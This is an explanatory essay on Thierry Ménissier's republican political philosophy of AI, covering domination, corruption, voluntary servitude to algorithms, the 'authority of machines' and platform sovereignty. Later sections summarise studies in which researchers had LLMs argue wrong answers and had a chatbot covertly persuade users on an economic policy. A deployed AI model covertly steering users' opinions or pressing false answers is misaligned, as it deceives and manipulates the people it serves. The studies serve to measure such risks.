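# Thierry Ménissier's political philosophy of AI: power, democracy and republican freedom

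## Ménissier's work and the republican idea of freedom

Thierry Ménissier is a French political philosopher at Université Grenoble Alpes who studied Niccolò Machiavelli, the early sixteenth-century Florentine official and political writer, before turning to artificial intelligence (AI). He asks how algorithms affect political freedom, the freedom of people who live together under common laws. He takes his main ideas from republicanism, a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through Renaissance Florence to the English, American and French revolutions. Most of his texts on AI date from 2020 and 2021, before generative AI came into wide use.

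### A Machiavelli scholar turns to AI

In 1995 Ménissier was teaching philosophy in secondary schools and translating Machiavelli for the pleasure of the language, as he recalls in *L'antimachiavélisme de Pierre Manent* (2014). He later wrote a thesis under Manent, a philosopher who considered Machiavelli one of the most penetrating writers on politics but rejected his dark lesson. Ménissier has since written books on Machiavelli, on the renewal of the French republic (*La Liberté des contemporains*, 2011), on corruption (*Philosophie de la corruption*, 2018) and on innovation (*Innovations. Une enquête philosophique*, 2021). His articles cover a wider range of subjects, and Cairn.info's author page *Thierry Ménissier* lists pieces on Dante, Nietzsche and rugby, as well as a 2020 article on whether AI is going through a "Machiavellian moment".

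From September 2019 to December 2024, Ménissier directed the research chair "éthique & IA" at MIAI, Grenoble's multidisciplinary AI institute. About fifteen researchers from the humanities and social sciences worked in the chair with computer scientists and roboticists. His final report, *Bilan scientifique chaire éthique-IA MIAI UGA 2019-2024* (2025), sets out three postulates behind the chair's work. The first is that philosophers need scientific and technical knowledge of AI, because they cannot judge the technology from above. The second is that philosophy can evaluate AI well only alongside other disciplines. The third is that conversation between older and younger researchers helps both find new subjects and angles. These postulates are about how to do research and don't commit anyone to a particular view of what AI does to politics, for which Ménissier draws on his earlier work.

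### Freedom under a kind master

In the republican tradition, freedom means not living under another's arbitrary power, even when that power goes unused. Its opposite is domination, in which someone holds power that those subject to it cannot contest or hold to account. Many liberals instead think of freedom as non-interference, so that a person is free to the extent that nobody gets in the way. A slave whose gentle master never gives an order and lets the slave come and go is free by the liberal measure for as long as the master's mood lasts. Republicans consider the slave unfree because the master could change his mind tomorrow and would answer to no one, so the slave has reason to flatter him and avoid displeasing him.

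The modern version of this definition comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls it "freedom as non-domination", and from the historian Quentin Skinner, who traced the idea to Roman writers. The definition also implies that interference need not dominate. In a talk given in Paris, *Neo-republicanism versus neo-liberalism* (2016), Pettit argued that those who equate freedom with non-interference must regard every coercive law as a loss of freedom. A republican can accept such laws to the extent that citizens control them through elections and contestation. According to a review of Pettit in La Vie des idées (2013), a French online journal, a kindly despotism may be just, in that it protects its subjects from one another, and still dominate them, because they have no control over the despot. Another reviewer, in La Vie des idées (2026), finds Skinner's continuous line from Cicero,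 Livy, Sallust and Tacitus open to discussion, but this doubt is about the idea's history and does not affect the case of the kind master.

Ménissier treats non-domination as Pettit's idea. In *“Recomposer” l’intérêt général* (2009), he groups it with the theories of Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls. He writes that all three describe rights-bearers cooperating in a shared political space, and that none depends on a people existing as a political whole. Ménissier wants to keep the idea of such a people. Two years later, in *La Liberté des contemporains*, he called the school of Pettit and Skinner "civic liberalism" and declined to debate it at length on the grounds that its members never treat a people or a nation as a source of civic community.

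Isaiah Berlin distinguished "negative" liberty, the absence of obstacles, from "positive" liberty, which Ménissier understands as taking part in civic life. Ménissier proposed a middle course between them, and one chapter of *La Liberté des contemporains* (PUG, 2011) is titled "Leaving the dilemma of the 'two liberties'". He accepts that modern people have private interests and will not give them up, but he thinks they can rise above those interests to form a common judgement. He suggests a regular exchange between juries and deliberative assemblies, which voice social interests, and elected representatives, who voice the public interest. Neither side would simply overrule the other, and the general interest would emerge from the tension between them.

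In her review *Envisaging the Future of Republicanism in France* (2012), the philosopher Sophie Guérard de Latour is not persuaded that this differs much from Pettit's view, since Pettit too wants citizens to correct their representatives by contesting them. She also finds Ménissier unclear on why participation matters. At times he follows Aristotle and treats civic life as good in itself, which fits badly with respect for each person's own idea of a good life. At other times he seems to value it, as Pettit does, as a means of protecting liberty. Both criticisms are fair, but a difference remains. Courts and elections that kept every automated system answerable would meet most of Pettit's demands. Ménissier would also ask whether citizens had decided together, as a people, what the systems were for.

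### The great, the people and fortune

When Ménissier writes in his own voice about not being dominated, he usually draws on Machiavelli. In chapter IX of *The Prince* and Book I of the *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli describes every city as divided between the great, who want to command and oppress the people, and the people, who want only to avoid this. In *République, ordre collectif et liberté civile*, Ménissier (2006) takes up the conclusion Machiavelli reaches in *Discourses* I.5, that a city should entrust the guarding of its liberty to the people because they have the least wish to seize it for themselves and will stop others from doing so.

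Machiavelli adds in *Discourses* I.4 that Rome owed its liberty to the quarrels between nobles and plebs, and that all laws favourable to liberty came from their opposition. Nadeau (2003), in *Machiavel*, bases his whole interpretation on this passage. He argues that good institutions prevent either side from winning, so a state's stability depends on the conflict that threatens it. He says that Ménissier's reading agrees with his own on several points. Nadeau also identifies a difficulty for anyone who wants active citizens. People who desire only to be free from domination have no particular wish to govern, and they become politically active only when someone oppresses them.

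Ménissier's answer depends on fortune, Machiavelli's name for unstable events that no one fully controls. No constitution can provide for everything, so a republic lasts only if its citizens can remake their laws when circumstances change. A republic has an advantage over a monarchy here because it can choose one capable leader after another, while a principality may collapse with a single family. Citizens also learn by governing. Machiavelli cites a proverb that people think one thing in the square and another in the palace, and Ménissier takes it to mean that any citizen who holds office can acquire a wider view.

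Virtù is the capacity to meet fortune, and has little to do with moral virtue. In a lecture, *Corruption, vertu et république chez Machiavel* (2013), Ménissier describes it as an energy of individuals and social groups that good institutions turn to the city's benefit. Its counterpart is *mala contentezza*, or discontent. People can desire without limit and find little satisfaction in what they have, so their ambition turns into frustration and resentment. Ménissier later applied both terms to users of digital technology.

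### How a people becomes corrupt

Ménissier thinks that republicans use "corruption" in a broader sense than lawyers, who usually mean a hidden exchange in which a private person pays an official for a service or for information. In 2006 he defined corruption as the capture of the state by a particular and arbitrary will that cannot be justified to other citizens. Corruption in this sense is very close to domination. A tyrant, a faction or a foreign conqueror can capture a state in this way.

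*La corruption du peuple* (*La Pensée*, 2021) takes up a harder case, the corruption of the people themselves. Ménissier admits that accusing the people of corruption sounds almost profane, since republicans tend to treat them as the standard of legitimacy. But he finds the idea throughout Machiavelli, for whom even well-educated and honest people are easy to corrupt. What counts is the quality of citizens' engagement, and Ménissier even imagines a republic that is totally corrupt although its citizens behave quite correctly.

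He finds four signs of such a condition. One is a fading love of country, by which he means attachment to the civic community. Individualism weakens it, as do religious or cultural communities, "digital or not", that split citizens into separate groups. He suspects that the modern state also weakens this attachment when it becomes a purely legal structure under impersonal, technocratic management, because people don't feel attached to procedures.

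Another sign is a weaker desire for equality. Citizens become less willing to apply the law to themselves, and they put their economic interests before public affairs. Machiavelli's model of equality, as Ménissier reconstructs it, was the Florentine guild system, which gave most of its members a public voice. He did not plan to level incomes or ranks, and guild members remained unequal in wealth and status.

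The third sign is the absence of conflict, which is counterintuitive. Where everyone agrees, citizens may have stopped caring about their independence. Ménissier points to Machiavelli's account of Florence, which weakened when the people had all but eliminated the nobles and lost their military skill and generosity of spirit. Finally, a republic decays when it stops rewarding and punishing conduct properly. If a man's past services shield him from punishment, he soon becomes so insolent that civic life dissolves.

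In his 2013 lecture, Ménissier uses a distinction from Machiavelli's *Florentine Histories* to explain how love of country can coexist with constant quarrelling. Rivalry does no harm when ambitious people earn their reputation publicly, by winning a battle or giving the republic good advice, but it becomes dangerous when they earn it privately, by lending money, protecting friends from the magistrates or entertaining the crowd, because they then acquire partisans loyal to them personally.

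Ménissier traces all four signs to one first cause, citizens' indifference to public affairs. He thinks leaders must provide part of the remedy by setting an example that keeps citizens participating. Machiavelli thought that the agrarian law of the Gracchi, which promised Roman commoners a share of public land, began Rome's decline even though their grievance was legitimate. From this, Ménissier concludes that a republic must sometimes restrain the people's desire. He also denies that "the people" is a thing with a permanent character. He holds that groups become a people when they manage to organise, last and influence history.

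The account has two weak points. Anyone who declares a people corrupt may be tempted to rule them without their consent, and Machiavelli recommends an almost royal power for cities where corruption has gone too far. Ménissier asks whether such a rescue would be the supreme corruption, but leaves the question open. The signs are also hard to apply to current events. He opens the *La Pensée* article by asking what Machiavelli can tell us about the French "yellow vest" protests and the crowd that entered the US Capitol in January 2021, but he does not say in the article whether either was a useful tumult or the work of a faction.

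### From progress to innovation

For Ménissier, innovation is the modern counterpart of the ceaseless change in Machiavelli's world. Manent had accused Machiavelli of launching modernity into endless movement. In 2014, Ménissier partly agreed. He saw some link between Machiavelli's thought and the pace of modern life, and wrote that economic and technological innovation was causing a dizzying acceleration that even established institutions could no longer resist.

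Ménissier (2021) develops this remark into a thesis in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?* ("Living free: what project in the algorithmic society?"), where he writes that innovation has replaced progress as the model within which people now live. Both give science and technology a leading part in the plan for society, but in other respects he considers innovation "irremediably post-progressive". He traces it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that capitalism advances through entrepreneurs whose new products and methods destroy the old ones. Believers in progress expected change to improve society, but Schumpeter's process has no such goal, and a firm that succeeds today can expect a rival to displace it.

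Innovation in this sense ties together technology, finance, social life and the management of public and private organisations. It turns any activity into a "project" that managers can program, cost and perhaps sell, and it makes obsolete older social forms such as salaried employment and the settled culture of a trade. States and citizens who inherited the hopes of the Enlightenment have become, almost without noticing, customers of the large American platforms. In the article, Ménissier asserts this change more than he demonstrates it, and he refers readers to his book *Innovations* for the full argument. A model this broad also risks explaining too much, because few features of a modern economy could count as evidence against it.

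The "algorithmic society" grew up inside this model, and Ménissier says the two terms are becoming nearly synonymous. He uses the expression for developed societies in which computing, digital networks, AI and big data have emerged together. It covers what users, firms and institutions do online, on platforms where algorithms shape the information people receive, as well as ordinary activity that algorithms assist. This assistance is sometimes visible, as when a car helps its driver steer, and sometimes hidden, as when connected objects exchange data with one another. The definition is therefore wider than social media and can include people who never open an app.

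Ménissier finds such a society ambiguous from the start. It gives people new means of action and perhaps more material comfort than any earlier civilisation, and it opens careers to inventive company founders, whom he compares to Machiavelli's new princes. But its economy produces wealth through new forms of exploitation and domination. Because users consent to most of what it does with them, he turns to the older idea of voluntary servitude.

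## Why users and institutions submit to algorithms

Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, wondered why whole peoples obey a tyrant who has no power except what they give him. He called their condition voluntary servitude. Ménissier uses the idea to explain why individuals accept the algorithmic society. He thinks courts, public agencies and companies come to obey AI for a different reason, their trust in its expertise. Both arguments date from 2021, when most people encountered algorithms as feeds, recommendations and simple chatbots on company websites.

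### Comfort, attention and consent

In *Vivre libre*, Ménissier begins with the "black box" effect, in which most users cannot see how a service works or what its designers wanted from it. He considers this opacity a basic condition for new forms of subjection. Users who don't know that anyone has made a choice are unlikely to contest it.

Ménissier argues that the companies behind online networks try to get the most attention from each user while providing the most comfort. They enclose people, without their knowledge, in filter bubbles, selections of content that match what a person has already liked. They also filter out whatever would offend users' opinions or contradict their values. Ménissier calls the result "a sort of digital opium" and fears that it exposes democracy to a mortal danger, the conformism that Alexis de Tocqueville described in the nineteenth century. Nudges add to this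 effect. They steer people by changing how a choice appears, for instance by ticking one option in advance, without taking any option away.

The claim about comfort is the weaker part of this account, because anger also holds attention, and a company may well choose attention over its users' comfort when the two conflict. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Facebook's attempts to limit incendiary posts spread them further, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected proposals to curb such posts for fear of hurting profits.

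Users submit to algorithms without being forced. They have legal rights, and many can afford the technology, yet Ménissier thinks the way algorithmic services work leaves them free only in a formal or minimal sense. He asks whether a society "totalised" by AI is totalitarian when it rests largely on its users' consent, and he draws on La Boétie to answer.

### Five causes of servitude

Ménissier finds five causes of servitude in La Boétie. People grow used to domination. They lose the habit of criticism, especially because they have no common place to talk and isolation takes away part of their humanity. Entertainment and pleasure soften them until they forget that freedom matters more than other goods. They are credulous, and a tyrant who cultivates his reputation turns their credulity into devotion. Finally, a social hierarchy connects the tyrant, through "little tyrants", to everyone who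 wants to appear close to power.

Most of Ménissier's examples from digital life fit one of these causes, though he does not go through them one by one. Rumours and false news depend on credulity, and an illusory online reputation resembles the image a tyrant builds for himself. Conformism now comes with uninhibited consumption, which corresponds to the taste for pleasure. Habit appears in the surveillance that people accept or carry out on one another, which other researchers have called "freely consented" and "participatory". He adds verbal abuse with physical effects, and a culture of irresponsibility that anonymity encourages.

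Ménissier's article has no clear counterpart to the chain of little tyrants, although one would have helped his argument. Influencers, advertisers and app developers earn their living by adapting to a platform's algorithm, so each has a reason to defend the arrangement and draw others into it.

La Boétie believed that people naturally want to be free, and he blamed their loss of this desire on a *mal encontre*, an unlucky encounter that turned it into consent to servitude. Ménissier suggests that today's unlucky encounter may be with a technical and social system that makes conduct both more impulsive and more mechanical. Users then submit both to the machine and to what he calls "regressive desire". Because he considers the algorithmic society fundamentally hedonistic, he wants researchers to study information, pleasure and desire together. He presents all this as a hypothesis and a research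 programme, and offers no measurements of what users want.

He closes the article by contrasting virtù, which lets people act on the world and enter into dialogue with it, with *mala contentezza*, the discontent Machiavelli describes. Ménissier argues that people with too little virtù remain endlessly discontented, and that constant digital assistance works against virtù. It gives people the illusion of greater powers, although they have not mastered the tools and do not know what harm producing them does to society and the environment. Their desire turns toward themselves, and they avoid the difficulty of approaching another person, which would force them to negotiate with their own impulses.

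This ending is compatible with the earlier claim about comfort if a service satisfies many small wishes but not the larger wish to act on the world. Otherwise the two seem to conflict, since comfortable people ought to be content. But Ménissier gives no way to tell a user whose larger wish is unmet from one who simply enjoys a convenient service.

### From trust to authority

Officials who consult an algorithm at work are not looking for pleasure, so institutions' submission to algorithms needs another explanation. In *Confiance en l’intelligence artificielle et autorité des machines* ("Trust in artificial intelligence and the authority of machines"), Ménissier (2021) starts from the trust that forms when people use a tool. People who book a trip through an app or transfer money online have to rely on a machine to do what they ask. He calls this trust the "cement" that makes the machines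 effective.

The sociologist Louis Quéré doubted that the word "trust" applies to objects, since trust is normally a relation between two persons. Ménissier takes this doubt seriously and asks whether a tool's reliability amounts to trust in the full sense. He also criticises the 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", written by 52 experts for the European Commission, because the guidelines mix technical criteria such as robustness with democratic values such as non-discrimination. He asks when assurance becomes giving up control. He suggests that people may hand over some of their prerogatives, most easily the burdensome ones that carry responsibility, such as those of a notary or an administrator.

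Developers make this easier by deliberately giving their products a personality, so that people approach them more as "friends" or "assistants" than as instruments. Ménissier calls these products non-human agents of social relations, meaning that people have expectations of them and change their behaviour in response, though he denies that they are subjects in the philosophical or legal sense. The conversational systems that came into wide use after he wrote fit this description better than most of his own examples.

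He then argues that people can come to accept this influence as authority, which he defines as the least disputable or most legitimate form of human power. A machine cannot have moral authority, since it does not govern itself or set an example of virtue. Ménissier takes a political sense of the word from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial person. In his reading of Hobbes, a public person has authority when subjects accept it as a credible author of its own actions and of theirs. Users who trust a machine's expertise implicitly give it this authority, and it becomes the impersonal "author" of what they do. Hobbes also wrote that authority, not truth, makes law. Ménissier thinks institutions are now reversing this formula, because they increasingly treat a decision as legitimate when the expertise behind it is good. He notes that this habit began with government statistics,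 long before AI.

The borrowing from Hobbes is strained. Hobbes treats subjects as authors of the sovereign's actions because they have agreed to own them, but nobody makes such an agreement with a scoring system. Ménissier's idea of a technological "as if" offers part of an answer. The term follows the philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who studied fictions that people know to be false but adopt because they are useful. Ménissier observes that companies and governments seem to present AI as if it were a credible author of decisions. Such a fiction can change how people behave without any agreement.

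### A court that follows the score

Justice is one of Ménissier's examples, and advice could turn into obedience in a hypothetical court that gives its judges a program to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. At first a judge forms a view, then reads the score, and sometimes disagrees with it. The program is quick and usually seems right, so the judge starts to read the score first. The court then requires written reasons from judges who depart from the score, but not from those who follow it. A judge who releases someone against the score takes all the blame if that person commits another crime. New judges learn the work with the program already in place. Nobody has ordered judges to obey the score, and they still sign every decision, but the score now determines most of their decisions. Ménissier's "authority of machines" describes this last stage, when an institution has built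 a machine's expertise into its work and people follow it as a matter of course.

Ménissier's published example is "decentralised justice", in which the parties submit a dispute to a procedure that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Because large firms use these procedures and public agencies help fund them, Ménissier infers that both have in practice authorised the system to judge. In some of these services, however, human jurors vote and the software only enforces the result, so people still hold part of the authority. He also imagines that officials might one day present a smart city, which uses sensors to manage energy, water and traffic, as the author of its own decisions.

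In *Vivre libre*, Ménissier calls the general danger datacracy, a possible new despotism in which the expertise of algorithms comes close to managing people automatically. He names recruitment, transport and justice as areas where AI already counts as an expert adviser, but he gives datacracy only a few sentences. Datacracy could consist entirely of officials following good advice, with no cruel or capricious ruler, and a republican would still object if the people affected could not contest it.

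### Milgram's experiments and deference to AI

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and many continued to the highest level. Milgram later described an "agentic state" in which people accept control by someone of higher status and no longer consider themselves responsible for their acts. In his article on trust, Ménissier asks whether AI can put people in the same state.

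Ménissier proposes experiments in which participants must choose between a person's advice and that of an AI system. The participants would include ordinary people, experts and public officials, and their decisions would range from a financial investment to the medical treatment of a close relative. In one scenario, a building catches fire and a trusted system tells the participant to leave by the window while a firefighter speaks through the door. Only some participants would know which advice came from the machine, so that researchers could reduce the effect of people's preference for their own species. The article contains no results from these tests.

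Ménissier returned to the idea in *Esprit critique et IA*, a June 2026 lecture in Toulouse on generative AI and universities. One slide puts Milgram's definition of the agentic state beside Ménissier's own phrase "authority of machines" and raises the question of whether the experiments have a new meaning, which the slides don't answer. Another lists "cognitive delegation" and the loss of agency among the risks for teaching and learning.

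The comparison with Milgram's obedience experiments fits some cases better than others. Milgram's volunteers obeyed an order to hurt someone else, whereas people who follow an AI system are often taking advice about their own affairs. A judge who defers to a risk score is closer to Milgram's volunteers, because a third person bears the consequences and the judge can blame the score.

Psychologists have since run experiments that resemble the ones Ménissier imagined. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and revise their answers. In most conditions the adviser was a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researchers told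 it to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct trusted the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. In a separate experiment, participants trusted LLMs more than human advisers, by 83% to 65%.

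These results support Ménissier's claim that people defer to machines, but not his account of how they come to do so. He describes trust that grows with use, whereas participants relied heavily on the LLM from the first conversations and became more cautious only when they saw it make mistakes. Taking advice also made sense, because the questions were hard. In a preliminary study, people choosing between two answers were right 47% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The finding about feedback matters more for institutions, because a judge who keeps a defendant in prison never learns whether that person would have reoffended, and so cannot correct misplaced trust as the participants did.

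*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies close to Ménissier's idea of concealing where advice comes from. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. An LLM wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued less and were persuaded more. They saw little point in arguing because they believed they could not change the chatbot's position. This motive differs from the respect for expertise that Ménissier describes, and is more troubling for republicans, who count on people to keep contesting power.

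### Servitude without a tyrant

La Boétie wrote about submission to a tyrant, but in the algorithmic society nobody orders people to keep scrolling or judges to follow a score, and algorithms have no will of their own. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, two philosophers whom Hamilton discusses, conclude that an algorithm cannot be a dominating agent. They think automated government might reduce domination, since it leaves less to officials' discretion, moods and pride. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, the bank's officials must be under the equal influence of citizens, and customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise the algorithm may pass on the will of its creators.

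Their condition helps to identify who is in the tyrant's position. On a platform, it is the executives who can change what the algorithm shows, and in the court, it is whoever can alter the program. Like the kind master, these people dominate others even if they never give an order. Hamilton adopts Pettit's definition of domination as a capacity to interfere at will and with impunity, and gives the example of a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of a power he does not control.

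The definition fits less well when nobody can change a routine at will. A court might drift into following scores over many years, and the people who run it might find the habit as hard to break as the judges do. Such a court may better fit Ménissier's idea of corruption, which begins when people stop caring about public decisions and does not require a tyrant.

Servitude can be voluntary and still be domination, because Pettit's definition does not depend on how the relationship began. A person who agrees to serve a master is still in the master's power afterwards. The ability to leave would give users some protection, but Hamilton gives two reasons why it is not enough. First, email, document storage and many jobs depend on services that collect personal data, so avoiding those services would mean giving up most of the internet. Second, people who leave social media still live under politicians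 and laws that its users helped to choose. He grants that some tools, such as Apple's option to refuse tracking, return a little control to users.

Hamilton relies on psychology far less than Ménissier, who has to show that digital services change what people desire. For Hamilton, the wrong is unaccountable power itself, so he can accept research that dispels some fears about the effects of social media algorithms. His argument therefore applies widely, and he agrees that newspapers and television channels may pose a similar threat to freedom. But it offers less insight into why people put up with domination, which Ménissier set out to explain.

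### The effects of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered field experiment. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into open persuasion.

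Other evidence confirms that open persuasion is powerful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found AI systems more persuasive than world championship debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The researchers attribute the advantage to how much information an AI system can supply quickly. When they limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

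The weak effect of covert persuasion is some evidence against Ménissier's worry about influence that is both discreet and general. It does not refute him, because the chatbot argued against its users' opinions, while he fears services that never contradict their users. The chatbot also argued about only one policy for eight weeks, so we cannot infer from this how years of agreeable content affect people's desires.

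The experiment also matters for Hamilton's argument, even though that argument does not require anyone to use their power. Domination still requires a capacity to interfere, and if covert arguments barely change people's minds, a chatbot's owner has less power over users' opinions than Hamilton supposes. The owner can still withdraw the service, change its terms or decide what users see, and most users have no effective way to contest these decisions.

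## How platforms gain power without being states

Citizens who want to contest a company's power usually turn to the state, which can pass laws, impose fines and send inspectors. This helps them only if the state has power over the company. Ménissier's *Les formes imparfaites de la souveraineté numérique* ("The imperfect forms of digital sovereignty", 2021), first presented as a lecture in December 2020, examines how much power states still have over the large American platforms, which he calls GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft), and their Chinese counterparts, BATX (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi). He argues that platforms erode public power even though they are neither states nor nations.

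### Bodin's sovereign and data without borders

The jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty as "the absolute and perpetual power of a republic" in his *Six Books of the Republic*, published in 1576 during the French wars of religion. On Ménissier's reading, a political society is sovereign when it chooses its own laws and can therefore organise its own space. Its power is absolute because it may legitimately put opponents out of action, and perpetual because in principle it has no end date. Hobbes and Rousseau developed the idea, and republicans gradually turned it into a guarantee of public freedoms. Liberals such as John Locke criticised it, but Ménissier thinks they only amended it.

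He calls this the institutional sense of sovereignty. It presupposes a space with borders, where the state administers and coerces, keeps some goods out of private hands and has a legal monopoly over public resources. Ménissier traces this idea of space to the seventeenth-century Treaties of Westphalia. But data routinely cross borders, and the companies that dominate their circulation have great power without holding public office.

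Ménissier concludes that Bodin's concept of sovereignty neither describes the power of platforms well nor gives public authorities an effective way to regulate them. In 2018 a French commission on research ethics in computing tried to save the concept, but he finds its report only partly successful as a description and disappointing as a guide to action. He sees more promise in new concepts such as theorist Benjamin Bratton's "stack", which pictures computing as layers of infrastructure and software that cut across state territory.

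### Nation, people and constituent power

Ménissier keeps the word "sovereignty" because it also has a popular and a national sense. He takes the popular sense from Rousseau, for whom citizens make public power legitimate by binding themselves to one another. He finds the national sense permanently ambiguous. During the French Revolution, the abbé Sieyès used it to defend representative government. Later, as nation-states formed across Europe, supporters of popular power understood the nation as a force embodied in a territory, a language and a culture.

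Both senses refer to constituent power, the power of a people or nation to found its own political order. Lawyers use the term for the founding of a constitution, but it can also describe a revolution, when the law has broken down and a collective force takes power and sets new norms. Ménissier considers constituent power the only indisputable source of legitimacy under the rule of law. A constitution gives ministries and courts their powers, and it has authority because the people are its author. A company could therefore acquire many of a state's powers without having the constituent power that makes them legitimate.

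### Why users are not a people

Ménissier asks whether users could form a "digital people" with its own constituent power, and concludes that current digital practices do not allow it. Part of his explanation is that early internet culture distrusted state bureaucracy and hoped the market would set people free. In his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), the American writer John Perry Barlow placed the online world outside the territory of states and expected users to regulate themselves through reciprocity. For people with this outlook, "digital sovereignty" was a contradiction in terms. Meanwhile, companies learned to make money in the same space by taking over the market in personal data.

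The resulting communities are huge, and Ménissier compares the groups within Facebook or LinkedIn to the provinces of a state. But their users are not citizens. They have no long common history and no culture deep enough to sustain a shared world, and they have made no explicit social contract or commitment to one another. He calls their condition "uprooted" and thinks it endangers freedom because platforms encourage people to express themselves while spying on them for commercial and sometimes political purposes.

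Rousseau's social contract is an agreement between citizens. Although every Facebook user has accepted its terms of service, and hardly anyone has signed a social contract with France, the company alone writes those terms, and they bind each user to the company but not to other users. This lack of mutual commitment is a better reason to distinguish platforms from states than their lack of history, which may change with time.

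Ménissier grants that users can identify strongly with a platform and share its symbols. In a letter of April 1527, Machiavelli wrote that he loved his country more than his soul, and Ménissier remarks that no user can yet say this of a network. He still wonders whether belonging to online communities weakens people's attachment to their country and their civic engagement. If so, platforms would contribute to the first of his signs of corruption, but he gives no evidence that this happens.

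### Taking over public functions

A company can do part of a state's work without having a people behind it. Ménissier writes that Google has become powerful enough to try to impose its technical standards and legal rules on states, though he gives no specific case. His other example is Libra, the digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019. He thinks Facebook's communities had become so strong that its executives could imagine claiming the right to issue money, traditionally a privilege of sovereigns. The project, later renamed Diem, is good evidence of a platform's ambition. But it ended in early 2022 after American regulators made clear that it could not go ahead, so it does little to show that states could not stop a platform.

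Ménissier also imagines that the large platforms might go further and one day impose their own tax rules on states. They might then claim to represent their users better than states represent their citizens, and negotiate for those users over taxes, security and social protection. He treats this as a case of "wild innovation", in which nothing limits how far the winners may transform the world.

Users might benefit from such a bargain, since a platform with a billion customers could perhaps win them better terms than a small state could. But they would not have chosen their negotiator and could not dismiss it, so they would resemble the slave of the kind master. For a republican, good terms would not make up for this dependence.

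Companies also exercise power through the design of their products. Ménissier quotes the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which means that programmers' choices regulate behaviour much as legislation does. Ménissier writes that supreme power in the European Union (EU) belongs to those who can impose legal norms, while in the digital world it belongs to those who can impose technical facts, including the behaviour a product prescribes. A parliament that bans anonymous posting, for example, has to find and punish offenders, whereas a platform can refuse to publish anything without a verified name. People can debate a bill before it passes and challenge the law in court afterwards, but a software change may reach them overnight. The comparison has a limit, because a parliament can also order a company to change its code.

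Ménissier returned to these themes on 9 June 2023 in a talk called "Sovereignty, discipline and control as concepts for a political ethics of artificial intelligence, digital technology and data", at a workshop on the philosopher Olivier Razac's book *Une société de contrôle ?*. Ménissier's final report on his research chair gives the talk's title and setting but not its argument. The title recalls a distinction that Gilles Deleuze drew in 1990. According to La Vie des idées (2020), Deleuze thought that societies were moving from discipline, which confines people in institutions, to continuous control and instant communication. In his slides for a later lecture, *Ethique et Intelligence artificielle*, Ménissier (2024) lists Razac's "society of control" among several new concepts for describing digital technologies, alongside his own idea of voluntary servitude in the algorithmic society.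 "Control" fits Lessig's point well, since software can regulate people wherever they are, but the slides don't indicate that Ménissier prefers it to his own terms.

### Do platforms depoliticise their users?

Ménissier fears that "apolitical" online communities will depoliticise human life, and he suspects them of serving a project of "soft and playful totalitarianism". He cites people's ordinary habits of buying devices without knowing where they come from, relying on free services that exploit their information for profit, and neglecting good manners online and the security of their data. He interprets these habits as indifference to public affairs, which he elsewhere considers the first cause of corruption.

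These habits are weak evidence that platforms cause the indifference. Shoppers can be just as incurious about their clothes, and people who ignore their privacy settings may still vote and go to meetings. The yellow vest protesters, who organised largely through Facebook, are also an awkward case for Ménissier, since a platform helped them to act politically. He could answer that a crowd that gathers quickly is not yet a people, because he thinks a group becomes one only when it organises and lasts. He would then be making the narrower and more plausible charge that platforms make it easy to mobilise but do little to help people build lasting institutions.

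### Founders as new princes

In *Vivre libre*, Ménissier calls the creators of start-ups "new new princes", driven by virtù and helped by fortune. He refers to chapters VI to VIII of *The Prince*, where Machiavelli describes several ways of gaining power. Moses and Romulus rose by their own arms and virtù. Cesare Borgia owed his state to fortune and other people's arms, and lost it after the death of his father, the pope. Others took power through crime. Ménissier does not say which of these rulers the founders resemble. A founder who depends on investors' money and another company's servers looks more like Borgia than Romulus, even if the product is inventive.

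The comparison is partly critical, because Ménissier mentions exploitation alongside the founders' creativity. He refers to André Gorz and Yann Moulier-Boutang, who use the term "cognitive capitalism" for an economy in which knowledge is a main source of profit. He doesn't specify who exploits whom, so the charge is hard to assess. The exploited could be the workers who make the products or the users who supply the data.

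Company founders do not rule states as princes do, but some have gained political influence far beyond their own companies. *Que veut (encore) Elon Musk ?*, a French article on the owner of X, describes powers so great that they call the sovereignty of states into question.

### A test on AI developers

Ménissier's diagnosis is about the platforms of 2020, so applying it to the companies that develop today's AI models tests his argument rather than reporting his views. *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs* (Berns, Dilhac et al., 2023), a later text that he co-signed, describes AI as a power that other powers make possible. It counts both public and private organisations among those that fund AI, develop it and prescribe its use. States may therefore be losing power to AI developers, sharing power with them or using them, and there is evidence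 for each.

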